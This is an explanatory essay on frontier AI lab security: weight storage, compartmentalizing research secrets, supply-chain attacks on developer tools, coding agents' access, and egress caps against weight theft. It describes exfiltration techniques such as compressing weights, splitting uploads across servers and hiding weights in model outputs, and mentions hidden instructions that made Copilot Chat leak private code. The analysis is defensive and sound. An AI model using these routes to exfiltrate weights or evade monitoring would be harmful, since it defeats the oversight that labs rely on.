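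Interpretability research loses the most from a restricted interface, because researchers often don't know which numbers they need until they have looked at others, and each new idea may call for a command that nobody has built. The lab can let the interface return more, including the model's intermediate numbers, but that would give a thief more information about the weights. Even ordinary answers carry a little of this information, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have already extracted one component of OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary API access. Experts disagree widely about how far such extraction could go.

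Central storage means keeping the weight files only on a few controlled servers. RAND's second security level for weights already rules out laptops, and even ASL-2, the weaker standard that came before ASL-3, limited storage to approved systems. Labs have nevertheless been slow to centralize storage. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards RAND's highest security level, said in *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to scale this back.

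A security team can't monitor copies of the weights it doesn't know about, and research produces many copies because every fine-tuning run makes another version of the model. Central storage changes little for people who test models, since those models were already on a server. People who fine-tune models must let the storage service file every version. Interpretability researchers can no longer copy a model to any machine with free chips, so they have to wait for an approved one. Storage is also not fully central at a company that sells its models through partners' clouds, because those clouds hold further copies. Anthropic requires these partners to run equivalent controls, including approval before access.

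Cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights affects the same researchers. RAND listed this among the steps labs could take right away, although the experts it interviewed disagreed about how far to go. People who work through an interface are unaffected, but an interpretability team may have to send its experiments through one or two authorised colleagues, who then spend their days running other people's code. A short list also leaves fewer approvers, and someone who approves twenty requests a day is likely to read them less carefully than someone who approves one. That could reduce the gain calculated above. Labs can probably cut the list safely only if they have built a good interface first.

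### Why ideas are harder to contain

None of this protects the knowledge of how to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a finished model faster. The term excludes raw data and the weights. They also note that knowing what doesn't work is important, so even a failed experiment can be a secret.

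These secrets can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a secret that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress in algorithms.

A cap on outgoing traffic hinders a thief who wants the weights, because he has to move terabytes, but it doesn't protect algorithmic secrets. Thiergart points out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, and someone could explain many of them in a half-hour phone call. More people also need to know these secrets than need access to the weights. RAND made this point in 2024 about model architecture, which researchers and engineers all need to know for their work and which an engineer can memorize and take out of the building.

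The same secret also tends to exist in several forms. A training recipe may be code in a repository, a page of internal documentation and something five people know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the lab then has to worry about stolen code, stolen documents and careless conversation. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, for example, is the design behind today's language models, yet it is compact enough to leak through a chat at a party.

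The catalogue lists 44 routes of attack, most of them taken from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones illustrate how protecting research differs from protecting weights. They include looking over someone's shoulder, watching or listening from outside the building, and planting a microphone inside it. Another is elicitation, in which a spy at a conference gets an enthusiastic researcher to answer friendly technical questions. Experts consistently ranked human spying and indiscretion as the most serious kind of threat.

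Former employees are another new route for secrets to leak. They keep what they learned after the company takes back their laptops and closes their accounts, and they may not realise which parts of it are secret. Some also take files. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a man with uploading proprietary technical information from his employer, a large technology company, before leaving to start his own company.

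### The third insight level

The RAND framework has five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level adds to the measures for weights at the corresponding level. A lab may still set different targets for the two, such as the fourth level for its weights and the second for its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to protect an idea from a given attacker, and leave the lab to decide which ideas deserve protection.

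A fictional example illustrates the levels. Dr. Chen helps choose training data at a lab. Another team there has a secret method that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
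| 1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's repository, which is open to any employee | The recipe, and every other team's secrets |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| 3 | An authorised member of the other team writes a summary without the recipe's details and sends it through a logged channel | The summary and her own team's work, with a greater chance of setting off an alert |
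| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; staff carry the summary between isolated buildings under a two-person rule | Nothing by remote attack on the other team's systems, because the teams share no network |

At the third level, meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, habits of discretion become formal rules. A lab first gives its research labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", according to how much harm disclosure would do. The labels determine where staff may store a document and who may open it. Computers enforce some of these rules, for example by blocking staff from saving a labelled file to an outside cloud folder. Staff must also lock up their notebooks and keep secrets off unattended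 whiteboards.

The lab then divides the work into compartments, each made up of a body of research, its files and systems, and the people allowed to see it. Each compartment has a written list of members and a codeword that reveals nothing about the subject, and members sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to it. Login permissions update automatically when the list changes. Software records transfers between compartments and raises an alert when, for example, someone repeatedly copies material from several of them into one place.

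Insider-risk controls apply to people with authorized access. The lab screens new hires for sensitive roles, spot-checks desks and devices, and runs software that learns how each person normally uses the systems and flags departures from that pattern. The software might well flag an employee collecting secrets for a competitor, but it might also flag a curious researcher who spends an afternoon reading about three other projects. The security team has to be able to tell the two apart without discouraging staff from taking an interest in other projects.

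Network segmentation splits the company's network into zones with few crossing points. An intruder who gets into one team's machines can't easily reach another's, and the defenders know to watch the crossing points.

At this level, administrators of systems that hold secrets also get temporary rights tied to a stated reason, much as Anthropic's staff do for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't ask for a second person's approval until the fourth level, and then only for the most sensitive ideas, whereas Anthropic already requires it for weights under ASL-3. The difference makes sense because a researcher may need the weights only occasionally but reads colleagues' notes all day.

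Compartments have to restrict software as well as people. If everyone at a lab uses the same AI coding assistant, and it can search the company's entire codebase, it may suggest a secret technique to someone who has no right to see it. Researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private repositories.

### OpenAI's tents

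OpenAI appears to have adopted compartments of its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a 2025 Financial Times report, describes a practice the company called "information tenting", in which employees could see only the projects for which they had specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing o1, then codenamed Strawberry, people working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric entry controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

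These measures don't correspond to a single RAND level. Project clearances and codenames resemble the third level, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place biometric entry at the fourth. A newspaper's list of measures is also little evidence of how well they work. It is unclear how many projects had tents, how many people were inside each one, or whether anyone checked that the rest kept quiet.

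The Decoder presents the changes as a response to accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider investment in security and denied that a specific incident had prompted them. Tents would be a poor defence against distillation, because anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers without meeting an employee.

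Strawberry also shows how long a tent can be useful. OpenAI released it as o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a few months after o1's first release. The tent may have protected OpenAI's head start before release, and it may still protect training details that customers can't see, but it could not protect the basic idea once the product was on sale.

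### What compartments cost

Compartments work best against a single stolen account or a single dishonest employee. In the imaginary lab, a thief who targets Dr. Chen gets only a summary of the recipe instead of the whole recipe. People who leave the lab also know less. Both effects help against the attackers the third level is supposed to stop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could achieve them within recognisable corporate structures. Defence contractors already maintain similar controls.

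But the summary may not be good enough, because Dr. Chen's colleague has to guess what she needs to know, and she can't see what he left out. If the recipe works badly with one kind of data for a reason buried in its details, neither may notice, since she knows the data and he knows the recipe. Research often advances when someone sees both halves of a problem. In their discussion of the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that exclusive compartments are especially difficult because AI researchers need to combine insights from several areas.

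Compartments also lead to duplicated work. If one team spends a month finding out that a method fails in large models, the lab has reason to keep that result from competitors, but its other teams need to know before they try the same method. A lab that restricts access to its failures as well as its successes will repeat some failed experiments. It could reduce the duplication by circulating a list of methods that didn't work, without details, though the list would also be useful to a thief.

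The size of these losses is a matter of opinion, and neither of the two sources discussed here puts a number on it. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity to a prohibitive degree. Her view carries some weight because she argues for stronger security in general. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict measures are expensive and work against capable attackers, but differed over whether the protection justified the expense. The RAND panel also included few people who would bear the losses, as the study lists only one of its 20 participants as having expertise in AI research.

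When a company restricts who may see its research, the loss it is least likely to notice is internal criticism. An employee who hasn't heard of a training method can't object that it is dangerous, and the people who do know about it have usually spent months making it work. The second RAND level includes protection for staff who report security concerns, but they can report only what they can see. In 2024 Anthropic said that it had shared its reports on dangerous abilities and its progress on safeguards with all employees, and it credited staff from different backgrounds with valuable suggestions. This is some evidence that wide circulation helps, although the company was praising its own openness, and safety reports are less useful to a competitor than training recipes. Still, the suggestions came from people whom a strict need-to-know rule might have excluded.

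A sensible lab would therefore use compartments sparingly, mainly for ideas that are valuable, easy to explain, invisible in the finished product and needed by only a few people. It could also clear a small number of critics to read across these compartments, roughly as Anthropic now lets at least 200 employees see its unredacted Risk Reports. Each of these critics would be a more attractive target for a thief, because one account would give access to several compartments.

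## Work laptops, outside software and code changes

In 2024 Anthropic ranked the compromise of an insider's device as the most dangerous route to its weights. A researcher's laptop holds her logins, code and messages, though it shouldn't hold any weights, and she uses it to request access to everything else. She also uses it to open attachments and install software written by strangers.

### The managed laptop

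Anthropic buys hardware only from vetted vendors and manages the configuration of its laptops. On a managed laptop, the security team decides which protections run, and the user normally can't switch them off. The team can also install updates remotely and erase a stolen machine. Anthropic monitors the health of its devices and controls which of them can connect to its systems. Letting staff open company files on their own computers would risk a breach like the one at LastPass.

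Researchers log in with a hardware key as well as a password. The key works only at the web address where its owner registered it, so even a perfect copy of the login page at another address gets nothing useful from it. After login, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and a thief who copies it can sometimes continue the session without the key. In October 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a popular tool for sending requests to language models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malware collected saved browser logins and cookies. Anthropic reduces this risk by ending sessions after a set time and by considering the context of each request, which would typically include the device that sent it.

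Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records what programs do on a laptop, such as which files they open and which machines they contact. It looks for patterns typical of an attack and can stop a program or cut the laptop off from the network. Because EDR relies on behaviour, it can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but only after the malware has started running. Research code can also resemble an attack. For example, a script that opens ten thousand files and sends them to a remote server might be stealing data or uploading a training set.

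Binary allowlisting blocks unapproved programs before they start and, unlike ordinary antivirus software, doesn't need to recognise them as malicious. Anthropic justified this control by citing industry experience but gave no figures of its own.

### Running something new

The strictest way for an allowlist to recognise an approved program is by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if a single byte changes. The security team can instead trust everything digitally signed by a particular publisher, so that updates from that publisher run without a new approval. The team can also trust everything in a certain folder, which is convenient but protects little if an intruder can write to the folder.

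Suppose the interpretability researcher studying invented legal citations wants a free program to display the numbers she has recorded. She downloads one from a volunteer project that doesn't sign its software, so her laptop blocks it and she has to ask for approval. Anthropic hasn't described how its staff do this, but in a typical system someone checks where the file came from and adds its fingerprint to the list of allowed programs. A new version has a different fingerprint, so she has to ask again when the project releases one.

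She might try to compile the program herself from its published source code. This produces a new file, so nobody could have approved its fingerprint. Some allowlisting tools can automatically trust whatever an approved compiler produces. That would let her run the program, but it would also let an attacker deliver malware as source code and compile it on her laptop. It is safer for her to compile and run the program on a separate development machine that holds few credentials. The security team then has to protect that machine too, as the theft of METR's API key showed.

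Unlike an accountant, who may use the same ten programs all year, machine-learning researchers keep changing their software, and each of their working habits requires the security team to make a different compromise.

| Research habit | Why an allowlist struggles | A possible compromise | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing new packages every week | Nobody can examine them all in time | An internal store of approved versions | Immediate access to new releases |
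| Compiling custom code to run faster on AI chips | Every build has a new fingerprint | Automatic trust in an approved compiler | Protection against malware that arrives as source code |
| Working in notebooks, where a researcher runs a few lines at a time | The code changes inside a program that is already running | Watching behaviour with EDR | The chance to block bad code before it starts |
| Using open-source tools that change quickly | Every release needs a new approval | Trust in the publisher's signature | Protection if a thief steals the publisher's signing key |

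### Approving Python doesn't approve the script

Most machine-learning code is written in Python, which is usually run by an interpreter, a program that reads instructions from a text file and carries them out, rather than compiled into a program of its own. The allowlist lets the interpreter start because its fingerprint is on the list, and the interpreter can then run any script, whether it plots data or steals passwords. The command line and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, have the same problem. Many Python packages also contain compiled parts that load into the running interpreter, and an allowlist that checks only newly started programs will miss them.

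Attackers used this weakness on 17 November 2026, when they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. They uploaded them to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. The packages included a file that Python processes every time it starts, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). A researcher who installed the toolkit and never used it would still have run the malware the next time she opened Python for any purpose in the same environment. While the toolkit worked normally, the malware read settings from up to 300 other running programs and copied credential files, including those for the code-management tool Git and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An allowlist that had approved Python would not have blocked the malware, though EDR software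 might have detected the unusual reading.

Controlling where packages come from and what they can access is more realistic than requiring approval for every script, since a researcher may change one fifty times in a day. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that teams should install packages from an internal mirror of approved versions. He also recommended building software in environments that are deleted after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking unapproved outgoing connections.

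Waiting before installing a new release also helps. Package managers, the programs that download and install packages, can ignore any version younger than a chosen age. In October, PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM release after an hour and 44 minutes. An earlier pair of malicious LiteLLM releases, in March, were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026). A lab that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided all three.

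Delaying an upgrade can leave a lab with problems that the new version fixes. FutureSearch (2026) had become cautious about LiteLLM upgrades, partly because of the March attack, and deployed an older version with a billing fault that the developers had fixed three weeks earlier. The same caution can keep a lab from installing an urgent security patch. Waiting protects a lab only if somebody else finds the malware in time, and an attacker could write malware that does nothing for a week.

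### From the laptop to the shared code

The researcher next changes the code that records the model's internal numbers and prepares a commit, a saved set of edits, for the lab's shared repository. Git lets anyone put any name on a commit, so Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on commits to the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. The signature shows which key signed the change. If that key is an ordinary file on her laptop, malware can use it to sign changes too. A key stored in a physical device that she has to touch is much harder to misuse.

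Someone else then reviews the change. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes and gives designated teams ownership of critical paths, the files and folders where a mistake would be most dangerous. A colleague on the researcher's team might be able to approve an edit to the recording code alone, but if she also changes a line in the file that controls who may read the weights, the team that owns that file must approve the change. This rule protects against a dangerous line hidden among hundreds of harmless ones, provided the security team has marked the right files as critical. Those files can be hard to identify, because an ordinary configuration file that loads an outside package may be as useful to an attacker as the login code. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes.

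Code reviewers mostly read what their colleagues wrote. When a researcher adds a package to the project's dependencies, reviewers see one new line, though the package may bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the lab has read. Dependency scanners compare each package with lists of known flaws and malicious releases, so they find old problems well but often miss newly published malware. Package verification checks that a downloaded file matches the one the lab expects, which prevents an attacker from swapping it later. Scanners are outside software too and can also be attacked. LiteLLM traced its March incident to a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner.

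After approval, the lab has to build the code into the package that its servers will run. If the researcher did this on her laptop, malware could add something after the reviewers had finished. A separate build service can instead take the approved source code and produce the package itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for proving that this happened. The build service creates a record, called provenance, of which source code it used, how it built the package and what the package's fingerprint is. The framework's levels describe how hard the record is to fake:

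- At build level 1, the provenance exists, but it may be easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building.

Before running a package, a server can check its signature, its fingerprint and whether it came from the expected source. Anthropic uses SLSA in its build process but hasn't said which level it meets.

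Provenance can show that a release came from a particular developer's account, but the Node.js newsletter Adventures in Nodeland points out that it can't show whether the developer controlled that account. If an attacker takes over the account and uses the normal release process, the malicious package will have valid provenance.

### OpenAI, twice in six weeks

On 31 March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version, without anyone opening an attachment or losing a password. The process had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to prove that its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, are genuine. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, partly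 because of when it ran, but replaced the certificate anyway.

OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The process referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, when it should have named an exact version. It also didn't require new packages to reach a minimum age before using them. Either precaution might have kept the malware out.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group, so this wasn't a non-state attack. It could still fall within ASL-3, because the attackers compromised a library that thousands of companies use, and OpenAI happened to be one of them.

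The hacking group TeamPCP carried out the attack on 11 May. It published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that the group had hijacked the temporary tokens that identify an automated release process. The malware therefore reached developers through channels they had good reason to trust.

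According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware reached two employees' devices, used their access to enter some internal code repositories, and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Malware signed with a stolen certificate would look like approved OpenAI software to an allowlist that trusts publishers' signatures. OpenAI replaced the certificates and found no evidence that anyone had misused them or that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property. An outside forensics firm helped with the investigation, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own.

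After the Axios incident, OpenAI began requiring new packages to reach a minimum age before installation. OpenAI said this setting would have prevented the download, but it was introducing the setting in stages and hadn't yet applied it to these two laptops. Keeping the signing certificates out of the code repositories would also have left less for the malware to find. Binary allowlisting would probably have helped less, because JavaScript packages run inside an interpreter that developers need.

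AI companies also publish packages that can carry the malware to others. In the same campaign, attackers released a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, the French AI developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package (LiteLLM, 2026). Using fewer outside packages reduces exposure even to malware that no scanner recognises.

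### How LiteLLM's own pipeline signed malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM strengthened its release process with signed images, a private release repository and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October, attackers still got the company's own system to build, sign and publish a malicious version of its tool, which has about 23 million downloads a week.

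The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes the attack in an account that LiteLLM confirmed after withdrawing an earlier explanation. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a master key for a platform that runs coding agents. Staff noticed the mistake and hid the file but forgot to cancel the key. On 10 October, an unidentified attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of the GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's permissions. The attacker used those permissions to steal tokens from two engineers.

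A release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and the account tied to the office laptop to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. This satisfied the two-person rule because the rule required only two separate accounts, and the attacker had gained access to both through one stolen token.

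Cancelling the master key would have prevented this attack, and limiting the agents' token would have made it much harder. Even without those measures, the laptop-bound account might have stopped the attacker, though someone with an owner's powers may have been able to change that rule too. Users could also have protected themselves by checking the build record for the release's container image (a ready-to-run package of the software), which named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A lab that automatically compared this name with the expected one would have rejected the image, despite its valid signature.

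### Coding agents with an employee's access

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. The easiest way to give it the access it needs is to let it use the employee's own logins. Malware on the laptop can then steal the agent's access along with the employee's. Help Net Security reported that the malicious LiteLLM release searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. A thief with a working login might be able to use the models on the employee's account, and perhaps open any code and documents the employee has connected to the agent.

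An agent on a company server may also keep its permissions overnight, after researchers have gone home, which gives a thief more time to use them. Agents may open hundreds of files in a minute as part of their normal work, so a thief who does the same is harder to notice. An attacker doesn't always need malware, since hidden instructions like those that worked on Copilot Chat can lead an agent to misuse its access.

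Michael Scott, the security chief at the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) that companies should trust an agent less than the person it works for, and shouldn't let it inherit all of that person's access. The researcher's agent could have its own account, which could propose changes but not approve them, with permissions that expire when the task ends. If LiteLLM had done this, the thief could have proposed a malicious change, but a reviewer could have rejected it. Anthropic's rule for access to the weights offers some protection, because an agent can't touch a physical key. But if the researcher obtains permission herself and then runs an agent in the same session, the agent may be able to use that permission.

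Running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, limits what they can damage, but it doesn't protect the machine on which a developer installs the sandbox's software. Tensorlake provides such environments, and on 8 October researchers found malware in the package that developers install to use them. The malware ran during installation, outside the sandbox, and reportedly stole GitHub tokens and the settings of several AI development tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Researchers caught it after about 11 minutes. Under certain conditions, cancelling a stolen token could cause the malware to erase the victim's home directory. A security team that cancelled the tokens before cleaning the machine could therefore lose the developer's files, but if it cleaned the machine first, the thief could keep using the tokens in the meantime.

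## Limits on data leaving the research systems

The malware in LiteLLM and in Microsoft's toolkit collected passwords and tokens, which a thief can send out of a company in a fraction of a second. Sending terabytes of model weights takes longer. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the network that holds the weights, ideally so that copying the whole model takes longer than the security team needs to notice and stop the theft.

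In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that a cap on outgoing data might keep an attacker from stealing the weights even after taking over every server that runs the model. Counting the bytes that pass through a cable is much simpler than keeping skilled intruders out of thousands of complicated machines. Anthropic singled out its limits on outgoing data as the unusual one among more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other careful companies.

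### Finding the flows, then capping them

The security team first has to find out what already leaves the network. Answers go to customers, logs may go to an outside monitoring service, and researchers send results to their laptops. Anthropic reported that introducing the limit forced it to understand and control these flows, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That benefit doesn't depend on a tight limit, because a team that knows every normal destination can notice a new one.

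Next the team caps the total data leaving all machines combined, because a cap on each machine isn't enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a scenario in which an attacker who controls 10,000 servers sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send a harmless-looking megabyte per second, the attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in under two minutes.

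The cap also has to be enforced somewhere the attacker can't change it, because an attacker who controls the model's servers can override any limit set on them. Greenblatt suggested using cables that physically can't carry data above a limited rate, with several independent devices measuring how much data passes through them.

Monitoring software checks for unusual volume below the cap. If a research server normally sends two gigabytes a day and has sent forty by lunchtime, the software raises an alarm, and the team or an automatic rule blocks the connection. An automatic block is faster, but it will sometimes cut off a researcher doing legitimate work.

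### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy a model out is

T = P × b / (c × R)

where P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), b is the number of bytes used to store each one, c is the factor by which the thief compresses the file first, and R is the permitted rate in bytes per second.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored uncompressed at one byte each, makes a file of 1.05 terabytes. Copying it takes 14 minutes at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, 2.9 hours at 100 megabytes per second, and about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. These figures are illustrative, because closed labs rarely publish the size of their models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its weights only as "multi-terabyte".

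The table adds a thief who compresses the file eightfold, and a much smaller model of 30 billion parameters.

| Permitted rate | 1.05 trillion parameters | The same, compressed eightfold | 30 billion parameters, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes | Under 2 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.9 hours | 22 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 1.5 days | 8.3 hours |

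A security team can also use the formula to calculate the cap from the time it needs to detect and stop a theft. If it needs a week, the cap for the large model must be below 1.7 megabytes per second, or below about 0.2 if the thief can compress the file eightfold.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

Labs compress models to run them more cheaply, so their methods have to leave a model that still runs quickly. A thief can compress a model further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach and claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal losses, which would cut the time needed for a theft from months to days.

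The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After compression and retraining, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, although Brown and colleagues had retrained it on a twentieth as much text. The evidence for the highest ratios comes from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but nobody fully tested whether that model still worked.

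These compression ratios also start from weights stored in two bytes per parameter. The worked example already assumes one byte, so 16-fold becomes eightfold. A security team should probably plan for roughly eightfold compression and treat 100-fold as unproven for a frontier model. Larger models may be easier to compress, as Brown and colleagues suspect, but a compressed model can also do well on a multiple-choice exam after losing abilities a thief would want.

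Attempts to make weights harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made, was more successful. It survived ordinary retraining, though it wasn't tested against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can't stop a leak, but investigators could use it to identify the server the stolen copy came from.

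### Traffic that must leave anyway

A lab that sells access to a model has to send answers to its customers, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the model's servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. If the lab sent a terabyte a day and the attacker could use all of it, he could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day without exceeding the cap on outgoing data.

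*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which has a co-author at Anthropic, proposes using a separate machine to check a model's answers for smuggled data. Language models generate text partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Given the same seed, the second machine can work out which words the model should have produced and flag answers that differ too much. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The check covers only data hidden in the model's answers, and nobody has published a similar result for a frontier model.

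By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company says the prototype is meant to detect tampering with its models. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the model output that passes between its internal systems. The signing has so far caught one harmless glitch.

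A lab can also reduce the total amount of data it sends out. Greenblatt estimated that a lab's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, or perhaps ten or a hundred times more. If that output can be compressed to less than the size of the weights, the lab could permanently cap outgoing data below that size, and even a patient thief would never get a full copy. Coding agents and models that reason at length have probably increased the output since he wrote, but much of the added text can stay inside the data centre because customers don't need to see it. His argument is weaker for cheaper models, which have smaller weights and are used more heavily.

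To compress the data, he suggested keeping copies of a weaker model, one whose theft the lab could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected network. The inner system then sends only the information the weaker model couldn't have predicted, and the outer copy reconstructs the full answer. He thought a hundredfold reduction in the data sent was plausible but very uncertain.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model to restate each answer briefly and then compressing the result. They also tested a method in which a small model outside the boundary asks a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, and only the ten answers leave. Counting only problems the large model could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and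 7% to 38% on harder ones.

The ten answers contributed less than those figures suggest. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and the small model corrected 67% of them when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did better alone (11%) than with the ten answers (7%). Shorter answers therefore look like a realistic way to tighten a cap, but cutting them to ten bits doesn't yet.

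The kind of product also affects how tight a cap can be. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who controls 0.2% of a service's daily users and hides data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. On their assumptions, stealing a 1.8-trillion-parameter model through text alone would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft would take about four months, or under four days with the same compression. A lab that sells pictures or video would be safer generating them on servers that have no fast connection to the language model's weights.

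### Slow detection

An egress limit gives defenders more time to detect a theft, but that time helps little if nobody is monitoring. Suppose a theft takes 12 days. If the security team has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting it on any given day, the rate Brown and colleagues assumed, the thief succeeds about 99% of the time. If the daily chance is one in four, that falls to about 3%.

Quick containment doesn't fully solve this, because the response starts only when somebody notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one security incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights. In 90 minutes, a thief could have copied the example model six times at 10 gigabits per second, but only half a percent of it at 1 megabyte per second.

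The limit also doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a disk, or one who stays inside and runs the model on the lab's own computers. Greenblatt, who noted that he wasn't a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about 60% that they would at least be a useful line of defence. His caution seems right for servers that answer customers all day, but research clusters should be easier to limit because most research results are small.

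### What researchers notice

The files that researchers move most often can look like stolen weights. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and it is often several times larger than the finished weights because it includes extra numbers needed to resume training. Moving a five-terabyte checkpoint to another cluster would take 58 days under a cap of 1 megabyte per second. The practical solution is to put both clusters inside the protected boundary, connect them with a private link and apply the cap only at the outer edge. This gives the lab a larger area to defend, since an intruder in either cluster may be able to reach the file.

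A checkpoint copied to the wrong place inside a cloud provider might never cross the capped link. Anthropic's February report therefore lists a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. A researcher who entered such a destination by mistake would get an error message.

Datasets and logs cause more everyday trouble. Suppose the researcher studying invented citations records 16,000 numbers at each of 100 layers, at two bytes per number. That is 3.2 megabytes for every token, so recordings from about 250,000 words of text take up as much space as the example model. Monitoring software that measures only volume can't distinguish her recordings from the weights. Even an ordinary 50-gigabyte dataset takes 14 hours to export at 1 megabyte per second, and during that time nobody else can send anything. It is usually better for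 her to analyse the data where it is and export only a chart.

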